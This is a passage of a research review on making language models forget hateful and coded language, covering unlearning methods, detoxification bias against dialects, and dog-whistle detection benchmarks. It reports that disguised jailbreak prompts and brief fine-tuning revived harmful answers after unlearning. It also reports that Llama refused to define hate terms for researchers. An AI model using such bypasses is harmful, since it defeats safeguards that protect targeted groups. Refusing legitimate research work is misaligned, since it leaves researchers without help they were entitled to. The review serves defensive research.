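On 317 plainly worded harmful questions from other datasets, ordinary unlearning reduced harmful answers to 0% in all four models. The researchers then disguised the questions with 20 prompts designed to get around safeguards. On the disguised questions, 21–42% of answers were harmful after ordinary unlearning, 2.5–28.6% after DPO, and at most 0.3% after Exclusive Unlearning. The table shows the share of harmful answers on the larger of the two sets of disguised questions.

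| Model | Untreated | Medical training only | DPO | Ordinary unlearning | Exclusive Unlearning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.1% | 52.6% | 5.3% | 22.9% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.2% | 58.9% | 2.5% | 23.3% | 0.2% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 11.1% | 52.6% | 20.1% | 22.9% | 0.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 26.6% | 45.6% | 25.8% | 41.9% | 0.2% |

Three of the models seem to have done worse after ordinary unlearning than with no treatment. The medical training is probably the cause, because on its own it undid much of the models' earlier safety training. Compared with medical training alone, ordinary unlearning more than halved the harmful answers in three models but barely reduced them in the largest.

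Two methods designed to work on disguised questions too had mixed results. Eraser, which surrounds the harmful training questions with random text, left between 0.3% and 45%. SKU, which trains a temporary model to be harmful and subtracts the resulting change in weights, left 6–12%. Ordinary unlearning did much better when the retain set was about mathematics, leaving no more than 11% in three of the models, so it doesn't always fail as it did in the medical tests.

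Exclusive Unlearning kept the models' medical ability. Their average scores on four multiple-choice tests stayed within about three percentage points of the originals, and GPT-5 rated their written answers about as highly as those of models with medical training alone. Outside medicine, the losses were severe. The largest model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 71% to 0.4%, and its score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell from 44% to 23%, slightly below chance.

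Sasaki and colleagues accept this limit and recommend the method for specialised models, not general assistants. A medical model that refused every non-medical question would also score close to 0% on their safety tests, so a score that low doesn't show that the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The forgetting also isn't permanent, since a treated model gave harmful answers about 40% of the time after further training on just 400 ordinary instructions.

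Broader removal is attractive for coded terms because nobody has to know the term. A medical assistant treated this way might well refuse to continue a post about thimbles, even if people started using the word as an insult after its training. But Sasaki and colleagues found that models still answered some questions close to medicine, such as requests for general health advice. A sewing assistant might likewise retain hostile uses of "thimble" because they are close to its subject. Training would also actively preserve any contempt in the retain set, such as an old tailoring manual's remark about dishonest Velmari.

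### Dialect and the names of groups

Few developers would make a general assistant forget everything outside one subject. They more often broaden a target by applying a toxicity classifier more strictly, and two studies from 2021 showed who is harmed when they do.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) detoxified GPT-2 medium by training it further on harmless comments and, separately, by three methods that steered or filtered its output. They measured the resulting models' perplexity on harmless tweets (lower is better). With one steering method, perplexity roughly doubled on tweets in the English associated with white Americans, but rose more than fourfold on tweets that mentioned minority identities.

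The gap widened as detoxification got stronger. The untreated model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on equivalent tweets in white-aligned English. Another steering method, at its strongest setting, raised that ratio to nearly 400. Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the training labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often misjudge it as toxic, and because so much abuse is aimed at minorities, their names appear disproportionately in toxic comments. A model trained on such labels learns to avoid the dialect and the names along with the abuse.

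Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found much the same when they filtered the training data. They used Perspective to remove documents from C4, a large web text collection, and trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on the rest. Their mildest filter kept 85% of the documents, and their strictest kept 22%. The strictest filter cut the chance that a harmless prompt led to at least one toxic continuation out of 25 from 44% to 17%. But the model's ability to predict text declined more for text about women than about men, more for text about minority ethnic groups than about European Americans, and more for African-American English than for white-aligned English.

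An ordinary quality check would have missed this, because human raters found the detoxified models' writing about as grammatical and coherent as before. Even after strong detoxification, Perspective scored some continuations as highly toxic, but the raters judged most of these harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30% of the texts Perspective flagged from the most strictly filtered model. Welbl and colleagues say it is unclear whether lowering Perspective's scores further would make human raters find the text any less toxic.

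In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 collections of training data for African American Language, their term for the dialect, and found it in as few as 0.007% of documents. They also tested 16 filters, most of which were more likely to keep white mainstream English than African American Language. Comparing the versions of C4 with and without its list of banned words gives an estimate of what the list removed. It cut the documents that a classifier identified as African American Language by 37%, from about 447,000 to 281,000, but cut the whole collection by only about 8%.

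That comparison is rough, because the classifier makes many mistakes. Native speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents they checked, and many of the rest were lists of search terms and musicians' names. More text in the dialect also isn't always better for its speakers. Deas and colleagues found that over a quarter of the dialect texts in C4 might be inappropriate for a model to imitate, for instance because they reinforce stereotypes.

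The harm also depends on the filter. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied seven filters to web pages that named real people. One widely used word list removed 4.2% of the sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. Perspective removed only about 0.1% of either. Two filters for general writing quality removed far more text and affected men more than women. The paper's survey of 55 technical papers found that most developers don't release their filtering code, so outsiders can rarely check which of these effects are present in a particular model.

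### Words that groups have reclaimed

Reclaimed slurs are difficult for a broad removal target made of texts, because the same sentence can be friendly from one person and abusive from another, but the target can treat it only one way. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), researchers asked members of the affected communities whether a moderation system should report each of a set of posts containing slurs as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and again if the author did not.

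*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, November 2026) tested four general-purpose models, four moderation systems and Perspective on 300 of these posts. No system agreed reliably with the communities, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black people. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

The comparison is a little harsh. The annotators judged reclamation on the assumption that the author was a member of the group, which a classifier cannot tell from the post alone. Chance and Chang also counted every "unsafe" verdict from one moderation system as a judgement that the slur was derogatory, although something else in the post might have triggered it. The general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o, were about two years old, and newer ones may do better. But developers often filter training data with classifiers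 older and simpler than any of these. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested the hate speech filter for Dolma, an open collection of training text, on queer slang. Examples with reclaimed slurs got the highest toxicity scores, and some other slang scored just as high, apparently because the filter scored words of praise according to their hostile sense.

It is debatable whether a model should use reclaimed words at all. Welbl and colleagues argue that because a model has no identity, it can't safely produce them, though they allow for exceptions. That is a good reason for a model not to volunteer such words, but a weaker one for removing them from the model entirely. If young Velmari start calling each other "thimble" affectionately, a Velmari novelist might want help writing a scene where two cousins do this. A model that doesn't know the affectionate sense couldn't help, or might treat the scene as abuse.

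### Recognising and explaining hate

A model needs some knowledge of hateful language to help a moderator, translate a threat or explain to a parent what a post means. Removing that language could weaken all these abilities, but the evidence is mixed.

Welbl and colleagues found a modest loss in toxicity detection after filtering. A toxicity classifier built on the internal representations of their original model had an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.73 for one built on the most strictly filtered model. That drop is small given that the filter discarded 78% of the documents, though the test didn't separate implicit harm from explicit. By contrast, *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* reported that a treated model became better at identifying toxic tweets, so making a model less likely to write hate doesn't always make it worse at recognising it.

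Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the opposite approach, adding toxic text to the training data. They trained versions of a model with a billion weights on the same C4 text plus varying amounts of 4chan posts. Models trained on more 4chan posts were better at identifying toxic statements in ToxiGen.

Their explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has separate directions to put them in, so rare concepts end up sharing directions with unrelated ones. They define a concept's entanglement as

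E = the largest |v · w| for any other concept

where v is the direction of the concept in question, w is the other concept's direction, and both have length 1. In a toy model, E fell sharply when a rare concept appeared more often in training. If toxicity has a direction more nearly its own, a developer can subtract it with less damage to everything else.

The results for the larger models partly support this. The table shows Perspective toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for a model trained only on C4 and for one whose training data was 10% 4chan posts. The last two columns give each model's loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

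| Steering | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, but it was less toxic at every steering strength. However, medium and strong steering damaged its general language ability more. A fairer comparison uses settings with about the same loss, such as medium steering for the 4chan model (2.85) and strong steering for the clean one (2.88). The 4chan model then does much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

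The benefit also appeared after DPO, when the model with 10% 4chan data scored 13.0 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 29.7 for the clean model. Above 10%, the steered models became more toxic again. These were small models, and Perspective may have missed much of their implicit harm, so the results don't support recommending 10% in general. But the experiment is good evidence that the cleanest training data doesn't always produce the safest model. It also suggests that filtering before training can make later removal harder.

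A developer can replace some of the lost knowledge by putting it in the prompt. In *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite toxic comments politely in 15 languages. When the prompt listed the toxic words in the comment, GPT-4.1-mini's overall score rose from 0.33 to 0.41. They suspect that filtered training data makes models worse at recognising such words, but their experiment didn't test this. The approach also needs a word list, and it would help with "thimble" only if the list included that word.

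### The price of each extra insult

Suppose a developer's training data contains 1,000 passages hostile to the Velmari. Of these, 200 use slurs, 300 use "thimble", 400 make insinuations about the Velmari by name, and 100 make insinuations without naming anyone. The data also contains 50 harmless passages that quote the slurs, 6,000 that mention thimbles, and 12,000 that mention the Velmari. No passage belongs to more than one group. The table shows what happens as the developer widens the target.

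| Target | Hostile passages removed | Harmless passages removed | Harmless passages lost per extra hostile one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slurs | 200 (20%) | 50 | 0.25 |
| Slurs and "thimble" | 500 (50%) | 6,050 | 20 |
| Slurs, "thimble" and "Velmari" | 900 (90%) | 18,050 | 30 |

Removing the first 20% of hostile passages also removes few harmless ones, but the harmless losses rise steeply after that. A developer willing to lose at most ten harmless passages for each hostile one would stop at the slurs and leave 80% of the hostile passages in place. To reach the last 100 hostile passages, the developer would have to discard text that mentions neither thimbles nor the Velmari, which is close to what Exclusive Unlearning does.

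The totals also don't show which groups the removal harms. The widest target removes every harmless passage that names the Velmari, including their history, their own writing and the articles that explain what "thimble" means. The model would insult them less, but it would contain almost no information about them and couldn't explain the insult.

A target that takes context into account would remove far fewer harmless passages. If a classifier caught 80% of the hostile passages about thimbles and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones, it would remove 240 hostile passages and 120 harmless ones, or one harmless passage for every two hostile ones. But a developer could build that classifier only after somebody had noticed the new meaning of "thimble".

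## Finding new coded terms and reading them in context

The hostile use of "thimble" is hard to notice among millions of ordinary posts. Whoever notices it then has to work out what it means and separate the hostile posts from the ones about sewing. A language model may explain a coded term well when a person points it out, but never pick it out unprompted. An experiment therefore tests different abilities depending on how much the researchers told the model in advance.

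### The FETCH! task

Sasse and colleagues designed FETCH! to test how well systems discover dog whistles. A system receives a large collection of posts and some of the dog whistles in it, called seeds, and has to find others. The right answers come from Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary. For each collection, the researchers gave the system a random 20% of the terms as seeds and hid the other 80%, with a similar mix of single words and longer phrases in both groups. A system gets credit for a hidden term if it names any variant of that term.

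The first of the three collections has about 16,000 Reddit posts, and GPT-4 had already identified a dog whistle in each. The second has about 300,000 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. The third has 7 million tweets, a million of which contain a string from the glossary. Sasse and colleagues call the Twitter collection realistic, but such strings are probably much rarer on Twitter itself.

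Precision here is the share of a system's suggestions that are on the hidden list, and recall counts only hidden terms that occur in the posts. The final score gives precision more weight than F1 does, because a person has to check every suggestion:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

A system with a precision of 5.5% and a recall of 8.4% scores 5.9 out of 100.

Sasse and colleagues first tried three older methods. Word2Vec represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, then suggests the words most similar to the seeds. The other two hide a seed in a sentence and use a language model to find words or phrases that fit the gap. Word2Vec did best on all three collections, and neither gap-filling method scored above 2.03 on any of them.

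### EarShot

Their own system, EarShot, compares whole posts instead of words. It converts every post into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Then, for each post that contains a seed, it finds the other post with the closest list. If "thimble" were a seed, the closest post to "Three more thimbles moved into our street" might be the same complaint with another tailoring word.

EarShot then extracts candidate terms from these neighbouring posts in one of two ways. In the DIRECT version, a language model reads each post and lists any dog whistles. In the cheaper PREDICT version, a toxicity classifier or a language model discards posts that seem harmless, and a keyword program picks out the most distinctive words from the rest. The table shows the best F0.5 score for each approach.

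| Collection | Best older method | EarShot PREDICT | EarShot DIRECT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reddit | 5.91 | 14.55 | 23.29 |
| Gab | 1.86 | 5.70 | 3.52 |
| Twitter | 2.47 | 4.63 | 1.17 |

(Sasse and colleagues write that the older methods all scored below 5, but their table gives Word2Vec 5.91 on Reddit.)

EarShot's best result is on the Reddit posts, the easiest collection. GPT-4 had selected these posts because it could recognise the dog whistles in them, so the collection favours any system that uses a language model.

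On Twitter, DIRECT may be more useful than PREDICT despite its lower score. PREDICT's precision of 10% and recall of 1.5% would result from making 20 suggestions and getting two right. Sasse and colleagues mention that it found "illegal aliens" and "illegal immigrants", which moderators would already know. DIRECT found 60% of the hidden terms, or more than 80, but only about one in 106 of its suggestions was correct. Checking all of its roughly 9,000 suggestions at 30 seconds each would take about 75 hours, which a large developer could manage. Some of the suggestions counted as wrong may also be real dog whistles missing from the glossary. However, DIRECT was unreliable, and with a different Llama model it found nothing on Twitter.

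Sasse and colleagues read through the output for dog whistles that the glossary lacked. On Gab they found "Wakanda", the fictional setting of the film *Black Panther*, which some users used in place of a racial slur. They also count "oligarchy" as antisemitic, but their example is a complaint about the "deep state" that doesn't clearly refer to Jews. The best system for Twitter found no new terms.

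The task's biggest weakness is that the hidden terms aren't necessarily new. Sasse and colleagues chose the seeds without regard to date, so a system might receive a recent term as a seed and have to find one that is decades old. The language models' training data may also have included the glossary, or articles about its entries. FETCH! therefore measures how well a system completes a partial list, which is easier than noticing a term soon after people coin it. EarShot found a few newer terms, such as "genderist", but it usually found older ones. It missed "jogger", which racists began using for Black people in 2020 after the killing of Ahmaud Arbery. It also missed emojis and phrases with common innocent uses, such as "Federal Reserve".

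FETCH! would be more informative if it split terms by date, with all the seeds from before a certain year, the hidden terms from after it, and a language model that predates the hidden terms. The toxicity filter in PREDICT also needs attention, because it tends to keep openly hateful posts. On Gab, most of the terms PREDICT found were explicit slurs.

### Searching one community's vocabulary

New coded terms are easier to find when researchers already know which community to watch. *Inducing lexicons of in-group language with socio-temporal context* (de Kock, 2024) introduces LISTN, a method that uses data on who uses a word and when, as well as the words around it. This can help researchers notice a term that spreads among a forum's regular members, even if each sentence looks ordinary.

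de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, applied a version of LISTN to 19.4 million posts from two extremist forums. (The study of reclaimed slurs with a similar title is a separate work.) One forum was Stormfront, which is white supremacist. The other was Incels, where men blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. For each forum, they took the 3,050 words that LISTN ranked highest and asked an expert whether seeing someone use the word elsewhere would suggest that the person belonged to the community. The experts accepted 1,401 words from Incels and 399 from Stormfront, or 46% and 13%.

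Those rates are much better than EarShot's precision, but the task was easier. Any distinctive slang counted, whether or not it was hateful or had a hidden meaning, and every post came from a forum devoted to one ideology. However, de Kock and colleagues deliberately included low-ranking candidates to supply wrong answers for their next test, which would have lowered the rates.

In that test, seven language models classified the same candidate words. The best, Llama 3.3, had an F1 of 80.0% on Incels and 64.4% on Stormfront. Many Incels words are easy to recognise, unlike "thimble", because users build them from a few parts such as "-cel" and "-maxx". Without the words built this way, the best score on Incels fell to 71.0%.

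This partly tests noticing, since the model had to decide whether a word was special. But LISTN had already narrowed the vocabulary to a few thousand candidates, and someone had already chosen the forums. The Velmari's enemies would be much harder to find if they posted among everyone else on a general platform.

### Explaining a term that someone has flagged

In the earliest large test of decoding, now mainly of historical interest, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 what the terms in their glossary meant and checked 5,760 answers by hand. GPT-3 gave the covert meaning in 8.5% of answers when the prompt simply asked what a term meant. Adding the word "secretly" raised this to 29.6%, adding a definition of dog whistles instead raised it to 43.7%, and adding both raised it to 54.3%. GPT-3 had evidently learned many meanings that the plain question didn't elicit, so a developer who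 tests a model with one such question may wrongly conclude that it has never learned a term.

When Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3 to list dog whistles without naming any in the prompt, it produced 69.4% of the glossary's formal or offline terms but only 12.9% of the online ones. Having a model list terms from memory can help fill gaps in a glossary, but it cannot reveal terms missing from the model's training data.

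*Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak* (Fillies and Paschke, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 69 altered terms that TikTok users had used in 2022. GPT-4 restored 79.4% of them to the original words, and 98.5% once the researchers added example sentences. These figures overstate GPT-4's ability. The prompts told it how each term had been altered, for example by sound, and the researchers adjusted the prompts until at least half the answers of each type were right. They added example sentences only for the terms GPT-4 had got wrong, so the second score could not be lower than the first. GPT-4 may also have known many of the terms from news coverage. GPT-4o-mini did far worse with the unfamiliar code words that Fillies, Robertson and Hancock later tested.

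de Kock and colleagues ran a larger test of decoding, with 300 terms from each forum. With only a definition of in-group language in the prompt, Llama 3.3 correctly explained 44.7% of the Incels terms. With fuller instructions and ten posts that used the term, it explained 90.3%. The fuller instructions named the forum and its ideology, but most of the improvement came from the posts. For Stormfront, the best result was 73.5%, and ten posts helped little more than one. Stormfront's vocabulary includes many acronyms and symbols, and seeing an acronym in use often doesn't reveal what the letters stand for.

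Example posts can also mislead. "Apache" can refer to a transphobic meme, but all ten posts that Llama received for that word were about real helicopters. The same could easily happen with "thimble". If one in 100 posts containing the word is hostile, ten random posts have about a 10% chance of including a hostile one, and even 100 random posts would include none about a third of the time. Whoever chooses the examples needs some idea of where hostile uses appear.

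In all these experiments, researchers told the model which term to explain. The results suggest that once somebody has flagged a new term and collected examples that reveal its meaning, a model can often draft a definition for an expert to check. The models in de Kock and colleagues' study date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. But models may refuse the task. Llama sometimes refused to define a term because it was hate speech, mostly when the prompt didn't mention that the question was for research.

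Because filtering toxic text out of training data could weaken this ability, de Kock and colleagues suggest separate models for writing text and for monitoring hate. They found that further training on the forum posts usually made a smaller model better at judging how radical English texts were, but they didn't compare filtered and unfiltered models. A developer might therefore remove hateful language from the public model but keep an internal one that can still interpret it.

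### Telling the coded use from the ordinary one

A developer who knows the coded meaning of "thimble" still has to find the posts that use it as an insult. Kruk and colleagues tested the method behind their Silent Signals dataset, which gives a language model a term's coded meaning and has it pick out the sentences that use the term that way. When they kept only the answers that stayed the same over repeated questions, GPT-4 had a precision of 96.2%, but this rule also discarded many real examples.

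That result came from a small test with 124 sentences and 13 dog whistles. To build the dataset, Kruk and colleagues applied the method to 100,000 passages, running it three times on each. When they checked 400 of the selected passages by hand, 85.3% matched the coded meaning in the glossary. At that rate, about 2,400 of the dataset's 16,550 examples would not match it.

Some of the passages counted as errors were coded uses missing from the glossary. For example, the glossary lists "terrorist" as an Islamophobic dog whistle, but some Reddit users applied it to liberals who support gay and transgender rights. If passages like these count as correct, precision rises to 89.4%. They show that a known term can acquire a new target, and that a model may detect a coded use even when the term's definition is out of date.

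In most of the remaining errors, the speaker was discussing the coded meaning to criticise it. In 2001, for example, the congresswoman Cynthia McKinney warned that Muslims feared the campaign against terrorism would become a war on Islam. A forget set built with this method would include some speeches like hers.

Kruk and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they did not tell the models which term to look for. Half of the test's 100 sentences contained a dog whistle. The table shows the accuracy of two models that had seen a few worked examples, and of 62 online crowdworkers, who chose their answers from a list.

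| Task | Crowdworkers | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Say whether there is a dog whistle | 66.8% | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Identify it | 49.0% | 71.1% | 75.5% |
| Give its meaning | 47.3% | 67.0% | 73.5% |

The models sometimes recognised that a sentence was coded but identified the wrong words as the code. A removal target based on those answers would include innocent words and omit the dog whistle. The crowdworkers did much worse, so a developer who pays crowdworkers to label coded posts may get poorer labels than a model would provide. But the dog whistles all came from the published glossary, so the models may have seen them before. The test shows that the models can recognise known codes without a hint, but it doesn't show whether they can notice new ones.

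Models also make mistakes on hateful posts in general, coded or not. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets, 17% of which annotators had labelled antisemitic. The labels followed the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition, which many governments use but whose treatment of criticism of Israel is disputed. The best F1 score was 0.66, which Llama 3.1 reached when the prompt led it through questions about sarcasm, coded language and the writer's purpose, and the researchers took the majority verdict from 30 runs on each tweet.

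Patel and colleagues tested whether models can apply a written policy and didn't report results for coded posts separately, but the models' errors are still relevant. Among 260 tweets that all eight models had misjudged, a quarter were quotations or news reports. The models also reacted to strings of letters, flagging a tweet about the baseball player Kiké Hernández and a mistyped "likes" that spelled an antisemitic slur. Two of the models did worse when the researchers added the definition's official examples to a basic prompt, so a developer can't assume that adding each new code to a moderation policy will improve a model's decisions.

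### Codes that the model has never seen

A model that doesn't know a coded term has to infer its meaning from context, and sometimes the context doesn't reveal enough. *ToxiFrench* (2025) gives an example from French forums, where some users write "Suédois" (Swedes) to mean people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. GPT-4o-mini took a comment that something was "no more expensive than teachers and Swedes" to be about prices, as would most people who didn't know the code.

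Tests with established terms can hide this weakness. In *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025), GPT-4 gave high hate scores to posts with semi-coded words for Muslims. But GPT-4 was prompted to rate how much hate the posts expressed towards Muslims, and some of the words visibly combine part of "Muslim" with an insult, so a model could do well on this test without discovering any hidden meaning.

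Invented terms make a fairer test, because no model can have memorised them. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) put fake slang into tweets about opioids and tested whether language models could tell from the context that the tweets might be about opioids. The same approach would suit hateful codes, provided that the posts vary in how much they reveal. If "thimbles" were an invented code for a group of people, a post calling thimbles vermin would reveal much more than "Three more thimbles moved into our street". The test should also include harmless posts with unfamiliar words, since otherwise a model that flags every unfamiliar word would get a perfect score.

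Even then, the model would be judging posts that researchers had given it. To discover a term by itself, it would have to compare many posts and notice that they repeatedly describe "thimbles" as if they were people, moving house, taking jobs and going to market. No single post would show that pattern, so methods like LISTN, which follow a word across users and over time, usefully complement a language model that reads one post at a time.

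### Do kinds of encoding outlast the codes?

A list of the ways people make codes might stay current longer than a list of the codes. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) sorts coded expressions by how people hide and recover the meaning, regardless of the topic or the writer's reasons. Its 11 classes, divided into 33 narrower types, include altered spelling, words that sound alike, abbreviations, ciphers, emojis, metaphors and roundabout descriptions. "Thimble" belongs to the class in which an existing word or sign gets a new meaning that its users have to learn.

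To test whether the taxonomy helps, the researchers put it into the prompts of three language models and asked them to find coded language in 2,000 recent posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Two trained annotators had already marked the coded expressions, which appeared in 44.8% of the posts. For comparison, other versions of the prompt contained one of four older taxonomies or no taxonomy. The table shows how often each model correctly judged whether a post contained coded language.

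| Model | No taxonomy | Best older taxonomy | New taxonomy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 80.5% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 82.3% | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 80.7% | 82.8% |

The new taxonomy did best with every model, but its lead over the best older one ranged from 0.9 to 3.8 percentage points. Two of the older taxonomies made all three models slightly less accurate than they were with no taxonomy, perhaps because the models gave less weight to kinds of code that weren't listed.

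The improvement came mostly from finding more codes, but false alarms also increased. Without a taxonomy, GPT-5.4 found 48% of the coded expressions, and 79% of the expressions it marked were correct. With the new taxonomy, it found 62%, and 71% of those it marked were correct. Firoozfar and colleagues therefore recommend the method for initial screening, not automatic enforcement. The method also can't determine whether a post is harmful.

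With the new taxonomy, GPT-5.4 was worst at detecting terms like "thimble", where an existing word or sign has a new meaning. It detected 71% of the posts containing such terms, compared with 95% of the posts containing ciphers. A familiar word in a grammatical sentence doesn't look odd the way an unsolved cipher does.

The taxonomy also worked in Chinese. Firoozfar and colleagues tested the same prompts, without adapting the taxonomy, on 800 of the coded Chinese reviews that Wan and colleagues (2026) collected in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 70.0% with the taxonomy, 66.4% with the best older taxonomy and 58.3% with none. This suggests that people make codes in similar ways across languages, which is some reason to expect those ways to last over time as well.

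Other signs also suggest that encoding methods change more slowly than the codes themselves. A 2014 taxonomy of Chinese codes already included sound-alikes, translation and historical references, and similar methods appear in the 2026 scheme. Of the 1,737 coded expressions in the English posts, 14.8% combined two or more methods, so people can produce unfamiliar codes by mixing old methods.

But nobody has measured the rate of change. The English posts cover only October 2025 to May 2026, and Firoozfar and colleagues say that testing whether the taxonomy remains valid over time would require samples from different periods. They also had to add types that earlier taxonomies lacked. Those types may be new, or earlier researchers may have overlooked them.

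A broad class can also last just because it is broad. People will probably always give old words new meanings, but a developer can't use that fact to predict which word will be next. Researchers could test this by fixing the taxonomy and a list of known codes, then applying both to new posts every six months. They could count how many coded expressions fit none of the 11 classes and how many are missing from the list. They should also check whether the models still detect the new expressions, because a code can fit the taxonomy and still go undetected.

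## Removing new terms as they appear

A developer who learns of a new coded term can delete it from the model or block it with something outside the model. Deleting takes longer, and repeated deletions tend to make the model worse.

### One update from start to finish

Suppose the Velmari's enemies begin using "thimble" as an insult on 1 January, and a moderator notices on 1 March. People who know the code then label posts for the forget set, while the developer assembles a retain set. The unlearning takes an afternoon. Testers then spend several weeks checking that the model no longer makes the insult in other wordings, can still write about sewing, and hasn't regained insults that earlier updates removed. The developer releases the new version on 1 May.

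If a term is useful to its users for L days, somebody finds it after d days, and the developer removes it r days later, then

uncovered share of its life = the smaller of 1 and (d + r) / L

In the example, finding the term takes two months and removing it takes another two. If people use "thimble" for six months, the model goes without the update for the first four, or two-thirds of that time. If they drop the term after three months, the update arrives a month after they stop using it.

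Now suppose ten new terms appear each month and each stays in use for six months. At any time 60 terms are in use, and a four-month delay leaves 40 of them uncovered. All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate which delays matter most.

| Time to find a term | Time to remove it | Uncovered terms out of 60 |
|---|---|---:|
| 2 months | 2 months | 40 |
| 1 month | 2 months | 30 |
| 2 months | 1 week | about 22 |
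| 1 month | 1 week | about 12 |

If finding new terms still took two months, 20 terms would be uncovered even if removal were instant. Faster training would hardly help. In *CURaTE*, Bae, Lee and Yang (2026) timed seven methods that train the model or an add-on to it, and a round of unlearning took only three to five and a half minutes. Most of the delay comes from noticing the term, labelling posts, testing and waiting for a release.

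The formula counts terms without weighting them by how often people use them. If a term gets most of its use in its first weeks, more than two-thirds of the hostile posts will appear before the update. But if removing older insults also weakens new ones, there is some protection against terms that updates haven't yet covered.

### Why repeated unlearning damages a model

If ten new terms appeared each month, a developer would have to make 120 removals a year. Researchers call this repeated removal continual unlearning, and methods that work once often fail at it. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) applied gradient ascent to Llama-3-8B one request at a time. After 25 requests, the model's accuracy had fallen sharply on both the texts it was meant to forget and those it was meant to keep. At ten terms a month, a developer would reach 25 requests in two and a half months.

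*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that repeated rounds of unlearning harm a model. The first is accumulative decline, in which each round does some damage and the damage adds up. The second is cascading degradation, in which earlier rounds weaken the model's memory of related texts that it hasn't yet been told to forget. When the developer later unlearns those texts at full strength, the unlearning goes further than needed.

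We can see how this happens in a model with one adjustable number, z, that gives a text the probability π = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each step of gradient ascent lowers z by an amount proportional to 1 − π. When the probability is 90%, 1 − π is 0.1. If earlier rounds have already reduced the probability to 30%, 1 − π is 0.7, so the step is seven times as large, although there is much less left to forget.

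Wuerkaixi and colleagues used NPO with a retain loss to make a small model, Phi-1.5, forget five groups of four invented authors, one group after another. The model's general usefulness score started at 0.524 and fell to 0.482, 0.447, 0.381, 0.309 and 0.184. The fifth round lowered the score about three times as much as the first. In a related experiment, they unlearned each group separately from the original model, to about the same degree, and the damage was smaller.

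Xu and colleagues point out that repeated requests with the same wording lower the probability of the words they share, and the model may then lose ordinary uses of those words. This problem would probably be severe for coded insults aimed at one group, because the posts are so alike. The forget sets for "thimble" and its successor might both be full of sentences about people moving into a street.

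However, cascading degradation can also help. Removing "thimble" may already have made the model less likely to use the next tailoring word as an insult, which would leave less to unlearn. The developer could measure this effect before each round and unlearn only what remains.

Later removals can also partly undo earlier ones. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, made Llama-2-7B unlearn biology, which cut its accuracy on biology questions from 64.0% to 36.3%. Its biology accuracy rose to 41.1% after it also unlearned chemistry, and to 44.7% after it unlearned physics. The model had regained 30% of the lost accuracy without further training on biology. In most layers, the changes needed to forget chemistry pointed partly in the opposite direction to those for biology.

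In the same paper, Wu and colleagues scored each method by the ability the model rightly kept minus the ability it still had but should have lost, so the ideal score is 1. NPO scored 0.943 when the model unlearned four science subjects together, but 0.172 when it unlearned them one after another. Grouping requests therefore seems to do much less damage, but it adds to the delay. If unlearning rounds happen every three months, a new term waits six weeks on average for the next one.

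A developer removing hate speech could go further and restart from the original model each time, with all the old and new terms in one forget set. Researchers who study continual unlearning usually assume this is impossible, because someone who asks a company to delete personal data doesn't want it to keep a copy. That objection is weaker for a collection of hostile posts. Restarting would avoid the damage that accumulates over repeated rounds, but the forget set would keep growing, and a single large round has drawbacks too.

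### How well the remedies work

FIT, the method Xu and colleagues propose, skips passages that closely resemble earlier requests, unless they contain something the model would otherwise keep. It then chooses a gentler or harsher unlearning method depending on how strongly the model's loss responds to the text, and changes only the quarter of the layers that matter most for that request.

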